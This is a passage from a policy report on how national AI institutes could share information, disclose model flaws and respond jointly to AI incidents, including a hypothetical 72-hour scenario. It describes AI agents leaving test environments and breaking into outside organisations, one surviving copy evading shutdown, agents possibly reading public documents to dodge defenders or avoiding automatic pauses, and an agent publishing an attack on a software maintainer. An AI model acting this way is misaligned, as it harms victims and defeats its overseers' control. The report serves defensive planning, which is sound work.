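FIRST admits a team after two members have vouched for it and one of them has inspected how it handles confidential information. AI institutes have good reason to copy this. They may receive transcripts containing victims' passwords, or instructions for getting a weapon recipe out of a chatbot, and a company will want to know who can open those files. It can't learn this from an institute's membership in the institutes' network, since members joined to work on measurement.

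*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership of FIRST and APCERT, the Asia-Pacific association of response teams, among its indicators of how countries exchange information on AI risks. Membership is a fair sign that a country's CSIRT can reach its counterparts. But it doesn't establish that the country can share information on AI risks, because its AI institute may belong to another ministry and may never have spoken to the CSIRT.

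Requiring sponsorship causes problems in an emergency, because some of the people involved will not have been admitted as members. The victims of control incidents in 2026 included a wiki and a state health department, and neither could have gone through a long application before getting help. Sponsors would also have little basis for vouching for applicants, because few AI institutes have handled an incident together.

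Other kinds of joint work can partly fill that gap. The British and American institutes agreed to test a model together, and a sponsor who has spent weeks testing with another team knows how that team handles secrets. Victims don't need full membership. A member could bring in a victim for a single case and show it only the evidence about the victim's own systems.

AI institutes should therefore keep sponsorship for permanent members and add a quick way to admit guests. The inspection should be strictest for institutes that will hold methods of misusing models. For criminal attacks carried out with AI, institutes don't need a new network, because national CSIRTs already have one. An institute could join FIRST as an associate or get to know its own country's CSIRT.

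### Sharing labels

The Traffic Light Protocol needs no changes for attacks by people using AI, because an attacker's server address is the same kind of information whether a person or an AI agent issued the commands.

Details of a dangerous flaw in a model are harder to share safely than indicators of compromise. Criminals who read a list of indicators learn that defenders have found their server, and they move to another one. Sharing a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model past its safeguards, is more dangerous because the description can be enough to use it. The Norwegian CSIRT could send a server address to five hundred security teams without much worry, but if AISI sent as many people the prompts that produced an anthrax recipe, one careless recipient could make the method public. Expelling that recipient from the group wouldn't undo the leak.

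Some evidence can create legal problems even for careful recipients. Longpre and colleagues point out that a report about an AI system may contain child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to hold or send whatever the reason. Only one of the 12 reporting systems they compared gave guidance on this.

Institutes can deal with much of the danger by sharing the warning separately from the method. The warning would identify the model and describe the kind of harm, how reliably the method works and what misuse looks like in the logs. It could go to every member under TLP:AMBER. The prompts would go only to the developer and one or two institutes able to test a fix.

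A jailbreak for one model often works on others, so an institute in Seoul might need the prompts to find out whether Korean models were at risk. The institute holding the prompts could instead run them on the Korean models and send back the results. That takes more work than sharing the prompts, but far fewer people would see the method.

AI companies already exchange such material through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, after working on its scope with their experts and lawyers for about a year (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 they had exchanged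 collections of jailbreaks, among other things. The Forum had also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which can restrict what rivals tell each other.

TLP mainly governs who may receive information. The agreement between the Forum's members also covers what recipients may do with it, and institutes should copy this. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. A company can't use a rival's report to improve its own product for commercial reasons. An institute could similarly promise to use a transcript only to respond to the incident.

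The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at its members, but it gives no figures, and its members have an interest in the sharing appearing to work. *AI Security Priorities* finds that too few companies take part, and that the sharing lacks depth on security and has no structure for day-to-day operations. Hugging Face, for example, isn't on the list of members, so the agreement covered only one of the two companies that needed to exchange information in July 2026. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies and to explore it with governments.

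For control incidents, labels work best on short extracts, because a single strict label on a whole transcript would keep all of it from people who need a few lines. Partners should also agree on which AI tools they may use to read transcripts, because an analyst who pastes one into a commercial chatbot gives it to another company.

### Coordinated disclosure

AISI already follows this practice when it reports flaws to AI companies, but this works less well when a flaw affects several companies. Many models can have similar weaknesses, yet a company that receives a report doesn't normally pass it on. Longpre and colleagues also found that even experienced researchers often didn't know where to send a report. The reporting forms that Longpre's team compared had between 7 and 53 fields.

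The reporting system FLARE-AI lets someone who finds a problem with an AI system fill in one form and send it to several developers and coordinators. Its partners include CERT at Carnegie Mellon, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that would sort reports by subject, so that Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama models and a government agency to those about cybersecurity. Both ideas would speed up the first warning, but they wouldn't change what a developer can do once it has been warned.

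Coordinated disclosure depends on publication becoming fairly safe once there is a patch, but a flaw in a model may never have one. The developer can block a set of prompts, but a slightly different wording may still work. Retraining the model takes longer and may not remove the behaviour. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued that machine learning needed its own disclosure process for reasons like these.

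Developers keep some control over hosted models. *AI Security Priorities* lists steps such as cutting off access, returning to an earlier version and restricting what agents can do. An agreed disclosure date still makes sense because it gives the developer time to take these steps and test whether they work. When the date arrives, the finder can describe the flaw in general terms and leave out the working prompts.

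Open weights are different because the developer can't recall them. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. During Log4Shell, owners of vulnerable copies of Log4j had good reason to update because they were possible victims, but the person holding a copy of a dangerous open model may be the attacker, who would want to keep the old version. Waiting longer before publishing the flaw doesn't help if those attackers will never update.

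The fix then has to happen somewhere else. If an open model were very good at attacking a certain hospital system, the system's maker and the hospitals would need the early warning more than the model's developer. If it gave useful help with a pathogen, the warning should go to health authorities and suppliers of the necessary materials. This is still disclosure on a schedule, but institutes would need a different contact list for each kind of harm, and compiling one during an emergency would be slow.

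A recent case from cryptography shows what such a schedule can look like. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. A software patch can't fix these weaknesses, so organisations have to move to newer encryption. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government then publicly called for a faster move, while the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

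The public therefore learned that there was a problem and what to do about it, but not how to exploit it. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had openly described attacks on two other methods in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), because those attacks didn't affect any system in use. Distinguishing between flaws that affect systems in use and flaws that don't is sensible for AI too. But the companies mentioned telling only the US government, although people everywhere use the affected encryption. If companies reported flaws in models the same way, most institutes in the network might not hear about them until the public did.

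Control incidents need a faster procedure. The victim mainly needs to know what an agent has done on its servers, and needs to know before the developer has finished investigating. Developers should warn victims immediately, in words that staff won't mistake for a routine flaw report, and keep the slower procedure for any software flaws the agent found.

Coordinated disclosure is worth keeping for hosted models and ordinary software. Its usual form fails for open-weight models, so institutes would do better to plan warnings for the likely targets.

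### Helpers and regulators

A company is more open with a team that can't fine it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. It therefore wants to separate voluntary, two-way sharing from incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority, often because the law requires it. In its view, joining a sharing group shouldn't trigger a duty to report.

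The Forum's members gain from this advice because they are the companies that would have to report. The advice still matches the experience of CSIRTs, which depend on people admitting embarrassing things early. People may never report near-misses in particular if each admission could start an investigation.

In a control incident, however, the company asking for help may have caused the damage. The Polish hospital in the earlier example deserved some discretion because it was a victim. But if a developer's agents had broken into a hospital, the public would be right to object to a government institute helping the developer in private without the regulator's knowledge. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI and Google both waited weeks or months to disclose incidents in 2026.

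Separation is also hard to maintain inside one government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies told the National Security Agency and the American AI institute in 2026 that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration then asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei compares the result to a secret regulatory regime. The government may have had good reasons, since intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research. But the next company with a worrying result will know that a private warning can lead to a request to stop.

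The same difficulty is more visible in the EU, which belongs to the institutes' network and also enforces the AI Act. The EU's AI Office opened an investigation after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident. AISI has no regulatory powers, which makes it an easier partner for a nervous company. It would soon lose that advantage if one of its analysts forwarded the company's logs to the EU.

A rule about the use of evidence could resolve much of this. The helping institute would promise not to pass on what the company gave it for the response, except where lives were in danger. The company's legal duty to report would not change, and the regulator could still demand the same records from the company. The regulator would lose only the chance to learn about an incident from the institute, which might never have received the information without the promise.

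The rule would need to come with early reporting deadlines. The Forum asks for enough time to analyse an incident thoroughly, because hurried reports can be wrong. That is a good reason to allow time for final reports, but the Australian case suggests that waiting doesn't guarantee accuracy. A short first notice that doesn't state the cause would allow early reporting and still leave time for thorough analysis.

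Institutes should adopt the separation in this limited form and write it down before they need it. The separation matters most for control incidents and least for attacks by criminals, where the AI company has less to hide. An institute whose government can't make the promise should tell partners at the start. It could still contribute analysts who work only with evidence the company has agreed to share with regulators.

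### Contact before a crisis

The volunteers who responded to Conficker and the researchers who responded to WannaCry worked quickly largely because many of them already knew each other. AI companies and governments have started to build similar relationships. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). It is encouraging that two fierce competitors did this without an emergency forcing them to.

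CISA went further and rehearsed incidents in two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through an invented emergency instead of working on real systems. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the participants came from industry, the US government and other countries. They looked at how companies would respond to an AI incident with several stages, and what information companies and the government could usefully share with each other. In the second exercise, CISA sensibly had the intended users, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, try out a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents.

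The exercises were mainly about cyber incidents involving AI systems, so they are good preparation for attacks that target or use AI, and for agents that hack. They would help less with a control incident that involved no hacking.

A sceptic could reply that this contact achieved little when it was needed. CISA had practised with AI companies in 2024, but in 2026 it still waited weeks for access to Mythos. Longpre and colleagues had consulted people from both OpenAI and Hugging Face in mid-2025, a year before the break-in, but the companies took days to connect their evidence. Close relationships can also make people too polite, and the METR and Redwood researchers admitted to feeling that pressure.

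The delays probably happened because the people who knew each other were not the ones handling the incident. Policy staff and researchers attend the meetings, while a security engineer on a night shift receives the alert. AI institutes should introduce the people who will answer the phone, and check about once a month that the numbers still work. An afternoon exercise twice a year would show them who can read an agent's transcript and who has to ask a lawyer before sending one. Colleagues who know each other may be too polite to criticise each other's work, so institutes could have people outside the working group write the critical review after an incident.

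Regular contact suits all three kinds of emergency and needs no treaty, shared platform or new law. It also makes the other practices easier, because sponsors learn whom they can vouch for and analysts learn how their partners treat a label. A small institute that can manage only one of the five practices should start with regular contact.

| Practice | People using AI to attack | Flaw in a widely used model | AI control incident | Verdict |
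|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission by sponsors | Use the CSIRTs' existing membership | Inspect how members store dangerous methods | Let a member bring in the victim for one case | Adopt, with quick access for guests |
| Sharing labels | Use TLP unchanged | Share the warning widely and the method with very few | Label short extracts instead of whole transcripts | Adopt, with limits on use |
| Coordinated disclosure | Use it for ordinary software flaws | Use it for hosted models; for open weights, warn likely targets | Warn the victim at once | Adopt in part; fails for open weights |
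| Separating helpers from regulators | Follow existing CSIRT practice | Protect what a company admits during the response | Protect it, but keep the duty to report | Adopt in a limited form |
| Regular contact before a crisis | Include CSIRTs | Include the teams that test and fix models | Include developers' night staff | Adopt now |

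## Which tasking and surge practices suit AI incidents

AI institutes that trust each other still have to decide who does what and find enough people to do it. Cyber responders have four practices that could help. They agree on a trigger for joint action, let one team lead and invite others to take on work, keep shared working documents, and contract responders in advance. The institutes don't appear to have used any of these in the agent incidents of 2026.

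### A trigger for joint action

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trigger of eight criteria, chosen from 27 candidates. Responders work through the criteria in order and reach one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries should act together, "alert" means they should receive a warning or an offer of help, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

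| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident? | Go on | Discard |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | Go on | Discard |
| 3 | Has an immediate danger condition been met? | Escalate | Go on |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess the related incidents together | Assess it alone |
| 5a | Has it caused a recognised kind of harm? | Go on | Skip to step 6 |
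| 5b | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | Escalate | Go on |
| 6 | Does its spread across borders require joint action? | Escalate | Go on, or alert in some cases |
| 7 | Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries? | Escalate | Go on |
| 8 | Was it a near-miss that could have been severe and could happen elsewhere? | Alert | Discard |

Step 3 matters most in the first hours. Under this step, responders escalate without waiting for anyone to be harmed if an AI system has given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or if a developer can't confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that there is little time to act in such cases and that no single organisation can see everything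 from the cause to the harm. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report any case of smallpox, however mild.

Step 4 is to look for earlier incidents with the same root cause. The time limit is about 30 days if the incidents share a technical component, 60 days if people used different systems in a similar way, and 90 days if different models behaved alike. The Australian and Hugging Face break-ins began about three weeks apart, so they would probably have counted as a pattern, but only OpenAI could have connected them at the time.

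The criteria leave out intent because responders rarely know it at the start, which suits incidents involving AI agents.

### Ten incidents and some doubtful results

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation:

- a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code for espionage in several countries
- sexualised fake images made with the chatbot Grok, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak
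- psychological harm to chatbot users
- a Russian influence campaign
- a related effort to plant propaganda in AI training data

Two of the five cases led to alerts. In one, researchers found an exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents. In the other, an AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The three discarded cases were an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, the Israeli army's use of AI to choose targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada.

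Some of these results don't follow from the written rules. The test discarded the Israeli case because it was military, but step 2 excludes no area of AI use, and the paper estimates the case's severity at the highest level. The test also discarded the ricin case, in which nobody knew whether the accused had used AI, but step 1 tells responders to keep such cases while they look for evidence. If investigators had confirmed that AI helped to make the poison, step 3 would have escalated the case immediately. The paper sensibly suggests adding a "hold for investigation" status.

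The case of the agent and the maintainer is also doubtful. The test assumed that the developer could still intervene, but nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model. Step 3 requires *confirmed* control, so a strict reading would have turned the alert into an escalation.

The severity scale worked badly for the fake images and the psychological harm because it measures deaths, money and damage much better than distress or humiliation. In the paper's main discussion, neither case reached "severe" in any category, so both escalated only because they crossed borders, but the appendix rates the psychological harm as severe. Chatbots cause this kind of harm continuously, so following step 6 would mean escalating every day. Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for a sudden rise above the normal level instead, but there is no agreed normal level yet.

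Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and the researchers applied them afterwards, without time pressure. The larger problem in an emergency is that the developer often has to supply the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI would have told an institute that it was in control while one version of its model was still running.

Institutes would do better with a much lower threshold for the first phone call. Any member could call the others if an AI agent or a model flaw seemed to affect organisations in two countries, or if a developer couldn't confirm that it had stopped its agents. A one-hour call among ten members takes ten hours of staff time, so a false alarm would waste little. The members could then use the eight criteria to decide how much more to do.

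### The coordination gap

A trigger is of little use if the organisations responding to it don't know what the others will do next. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies have this weakness. The policies describe the tests a model must pass and when the company will hold it back, but include little about how companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure should work together if these precautions fail.

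Mengesha blames incentives. Everyone benefits from a well-prepared response, but the cost falls on whoever pays for standby staff or delays a product, so each organisation has reason to leave the work to others. Companies also gain from staying vague, because a published commitment limits what they can do later. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments modelled on climate change, players contributed much less to preventing a catastrophe when they didn't know how much was needed, even though they all wanted to prevent it.

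The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for responding to them. A developer might write that if its agents entered an outsider's server, it would stop every copy of the model within two hours and call the victim within four. The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to warn hospitals.

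One objection is that nobody could force a company to follow its plan. Companies might file impressive plans that they had no staff to carry out, and the company whose AI agents caused the next emergency might not have joined. Mengesha accepts that plans could be empty and that a registry could create false confidence. The reply is that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, especially if people need practice. A few willing countries or companies could start, and others could join later using the same procedures.

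This reply is convincing for a simple registry, which needs only some scenarios, a few participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. It is weaker for the penalties Mengesha also suggests, such as a bond a company would lose if it failed to act. Those would probably need legislation, which would bring back the delay. Plans also need testing, as England's health service learned from WannaCry. Institutes could test them by calling a company one night and asking it to carry out the first two steps of its plan.

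### A lead team that invites others

Like the Conficker volunteers, AI institutes would need someone to divide up the work, and choosing that leader would be awkward. The institute in the developer's country may have the best access to the company but also the strongest reason to protect it. An institute in a victim's country may know the damage well but have no access to the model.

A practical arrangement is for the institute on duty to lead at first, whichever country it is in. After a day, the members could move the lead to the institute with the best access to evidence. The leader would invite other institutes to take on tasks rather than order them to. Each invitation would contain one question, the evidence needed to answer it and a deadline, and an institute that didn't accept within an hour would count as having declined. The leader could then ask another institute, whereas FIRST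 spent days waiting for a reply during the Melissa outbreak.

To send useful invitations, the leader must know what each institute can do. Gomez and colleagues found no such information for AI. In their sixth step, responders judge whether an affected country can cope alone, but they have no good way to do this during an incident. In public health, 196 countries report every year on 15 areas of preparedness. Ten AI institutes could start with one page each, listing the languages their staff speak, the models they can access and the people who can read an agent's transcript.

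Inviting people to take on tasks works well for analysis, where a refusal delays the work by an hour. It works less well for containment, because the leader can't make a developer stop its agents. Technical staff shouldn't decide alone whether to ask a company to switch off a model that hospitals use. They can estimate the danger of leaving it running, but an accountable official has to weigh that against the harm of switching it off.

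### Shared working documents

A public list of affected products, like the Dutch one for Log4Shell, would suit a flaw in a widely used model, since a clinic may not know which model its booking assistant uses. Suppliers could add their products to the list and say whether they had installed a fix, without revealing how to exploit the flaw. Public lists also suit attacks by people using AI, since defenders need the same indicators of compromise as in any other attack.

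A detailed public document could be dangerous during an AI control incident. An agent that is still running and can reach the internet might read it to learn which of its servers the defenders have found. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents used a public wiki in 2026, and an agent could check a page every minute. Agents or pranksters could also submit hundreds of believable false entries.

Institutes should therefore keep a private working document during a control incident and publish short notices from it. The document should separate what people have observed from what they think it means, and list who is checking each point. During WannaCry, one researcher's mistaken finding about the kill switch could have restarted the attack if a colleague hadn't tested it.

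### Staffing one post around the clock

Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.8 people, or about five, if each works 35 of the week's 168 hours. If institutes in three time zones each cover eight hours a day, each has to fill 56 hours a week, which takes 1.6 people.

In winter, Tokyo could work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., London from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. and Washington from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m., all in local time. Together they would cover the whole day without a night shift, though each would still work weekends. If holidays and illness leave staff available for 44 weeks a year, the post takes 5.7 people at a single institute, or 1.9 at each of three.

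The saving matters a great deal to small teams. The American institute had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). Staffing one post around the clock without partners would have taken about a quarter of them. One post is only enough to answer the phone, and an incident might also need one person to read transcripts and another to examine the victims' servers. Staffing three posts around the clock would take 14.4 people at one institute, or 4.8 at each of three, before allowing for holidays.

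The calculation assumes that each institute can continue the others' work. If a developer lets only British staff read its transcripts, the work stops at 4 p.m. in London unless the British institute finds staff for a night shift. Handing work across time zones therefore saves staff only if the developer has agreed beforehand to let all three institutes see the evidence.

### An AI expert reserve

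An AI version of the EU Cybersecurity Reserve would need people who can test models, investigate tampered data or work out why agents behaved as they did. In a study of only the United States, the Institute for Law & AI divides the necessary skills into eight groups and finds that most experts work outside government. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of them. Others work at universities, at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, or at federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE.

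The institute recommends a national reserve of experts who would keep their normal jobs, train together and work for the government briefly during a crisis. The government would vet them in advance and keep them on "zero-hour" status until it needed them. This is a good model for other countries too, but it has several problems.

**Conflicts of interest.** Many experts own shares in the companies they might investigate and are unlikely to sell those shares for two weeks of government work. They would also return to their employers afterwards. Former employees can have divided loyalties too. The New York Times describes the UK's AISI as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google, whose knowledge of the companies also makes them useful. A reserve could bar people from cases involving their employer or a company whose shares they own. Experts from a rival company would need the developer's consent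 to read its transcripts. Because there are so few leading companies, these rules could exclude much of the reserve from any one case.

In the United States, a Secret security clearance usually takes several months, and the highest level often takes a year or more. Only citizens can get a clearance, and most people in the country with AI doctorates were born abroad. Moving a clearance from one agency to another can take weeks or months. The fee for a first Top Secret clearance starts at just over $5,000, so vetting 40 people would cost a little over $200,000. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, and governments can address it by vetting people early. International teams should keep as much of their work as possible unclassified.

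Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that placing an order takes weeks even when the American government already has a suitable contract. Even the EU Reserve's 48-hour limit for answering a request would be too long for the first night of an AI incident. An AI reserve would also need permanent staff who could check its experts' advice.

**Computing power and access to models.** An expert with only a laptop can't do much with a thousand transcripts, and can't rerun an agent's task without the model. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends that the American institute agree with the companies on emergency access to their models, and arrange to use secure government computers until it has its own. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the full proposal, describes a separate emergency response section within an enlarged institute. Arranging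 access should come before building a large reserve of analysts, because a small team with access to the model may achieve more than a much larger one without it.

An AI reserve is most useful from about the second day of an incident. Cyber firms can already help victims clean their servers, so a small reserve should concentrate on studying the model and the agents' records.

### An agent incident over 72 hours

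Suppose a Californian developer's agents leave their test environment and break into a shipping company in Japan, a university in Canada and a medical laboratory in Britain. The shipping company notices at 10 a.m. on a Monday, when it is 5 p.m. on Sunday in California.

At **hour 0**, the company finds a strange program copying passwords and tells Japan's national CSIRT, which starts *triage*. The incident looks like an ordinary break-in, so staff have no reason to call the country's AI institute.

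In hour 4, the CSIRT *shares indicators of compromise* with other national teams. The night shift in Canada finds the same server address in the university's logs. The program's fingerprint doesn't help, because the agents wrote a new program for each victim.

**Hour 6.** The address belongs to the developer. The Japanese CSIRT uses a *contact list* to call the developer's night engineer, and also calls Japan's AI institute. The engineer sees a scheduled test and assumes it is harmless. He can't send records without a lawyer, so the CSIRT has used the list to reach the right company but not a person with enough authority to release them.

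By hour 7, the incident has victims in two countries, which meets the trigger for a joint call. The Tokyo shift is ending, so London takes the lead. The members can agree to start, but they can't judge the severity because nobody outside the company knows what the agents took.

**At hour 12**, London, as *lead team*, invites the Canadians to examine the university's server. The developer's lawyers release the transcripts only to the British institute, which can pass on questions but not the evidence. When Washington takes over as lead at hour 15, its analyst can't read the transcripts.

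At hour 16, the developer says it has stopped the test, but it has missed one of the copies of its agents. Only the developer can count these copies, whereas in ordinary *containment* defenders could disconnect the attacking machine and check their own networks. Six hours later, the British laboratory reports a new break-in.

At hour 30, a cybersecurity firm contracted in advance starts cleaning the laboratory's servers. The British institute also wants help with the transcripts and has six experts in reserve, but it can use only one of them. Three of the others work for the developer or own its shares. The other two work for a rival, and the developer won't let them see the records.

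At hour 48, the shared working document contains two explanations. One analyst thinks the agents obeyed instructions hidden in a web page, and another thinks they acted without any such instructions. Recording both is better than choosing too early, but settling the question requires repeating the task on the same model, which none of the institutes can access.

**At hour 60**, staff *escalate* the case to officials, who must decide whether to ask the developer to suspend a public product that uses the model. No international body exists to advise them on AI incidents, as EU-CyCLONe does for cyber incidents, and the developer may refuse because thousands of customers depend on the product.

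At hour 72, the developer reports that every copy has stopped, and the institutes publish a joint notice listing the server addresses. Other organisations can search for those addresses, but a search would miss any victim the agents had reached from an undiscovered server.

The institutes could have avoided several of these delays with little effort. If the developer had given its night engineer authority to stop a test and had agreed beforehand which institutes could read transcripts, the institutes might have understood the incident by the end of the first day. They would still have depended on the developer to find the missing copy and suspend the product.

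### Powers to stop a system

Cyber response networks can't order anyone to switch off a system. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the UK to legislate for that power in AI emergencies. *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary of the think tank's proposals by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

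The case for such powers is stronger in AI incidents than in most cyber incidents. A hospital under attack usually wants the attack to stop as much as the responders do, but an AI developer may lose customers by suspending a model and may sincerely think the danger is small. Gomez and colleagues add that developers often see the first signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them. In the hypothetical case, an official with legal powers could have ended the argument at hour 60.

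The argument for relying on voluntary help is that it arrives sooner. OpenAI began stopping its hacking test within hours of an alert, without being ordered to. Before issuing an order, an official would have to learn which company was involved, understand the problem and write instructions the company could follow. The British and Japanese governments might also have trouble enforcing an order against a company in California, and laws granting new powers could take years to pass.

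That is a good reason to start with voluntary arrangements, but not to rely on them alone. They work best when the company wants help, and emergency powers are for the rare case when it refuses. The powers should belong to a minister or regulator, so that the institutes remain helpers. Governments can save time by drafting the orders beforehand. Chatham House similarly argues that improvising everything would be too slow in an AI crisis and that countries should have options ready, even without a comprehensive treaty.

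Phone calls and legal orders may come too late to stop agents that spread within minutes. Gomez and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically because prices can collapse faster than people can discuss what to do. A developer could set its systems to pause all agents using a model when one of them contacts a forbidden server. Some pauses would be false alarms, and a clever agent might avoid triggering one. An automatic pause also works only on computers that the developer controls. If a criminal group were running an open-weight model on its own machines, responders would have to find those machines and get the hosting company or the police to disconnect them, as they do with other attackers' servers.
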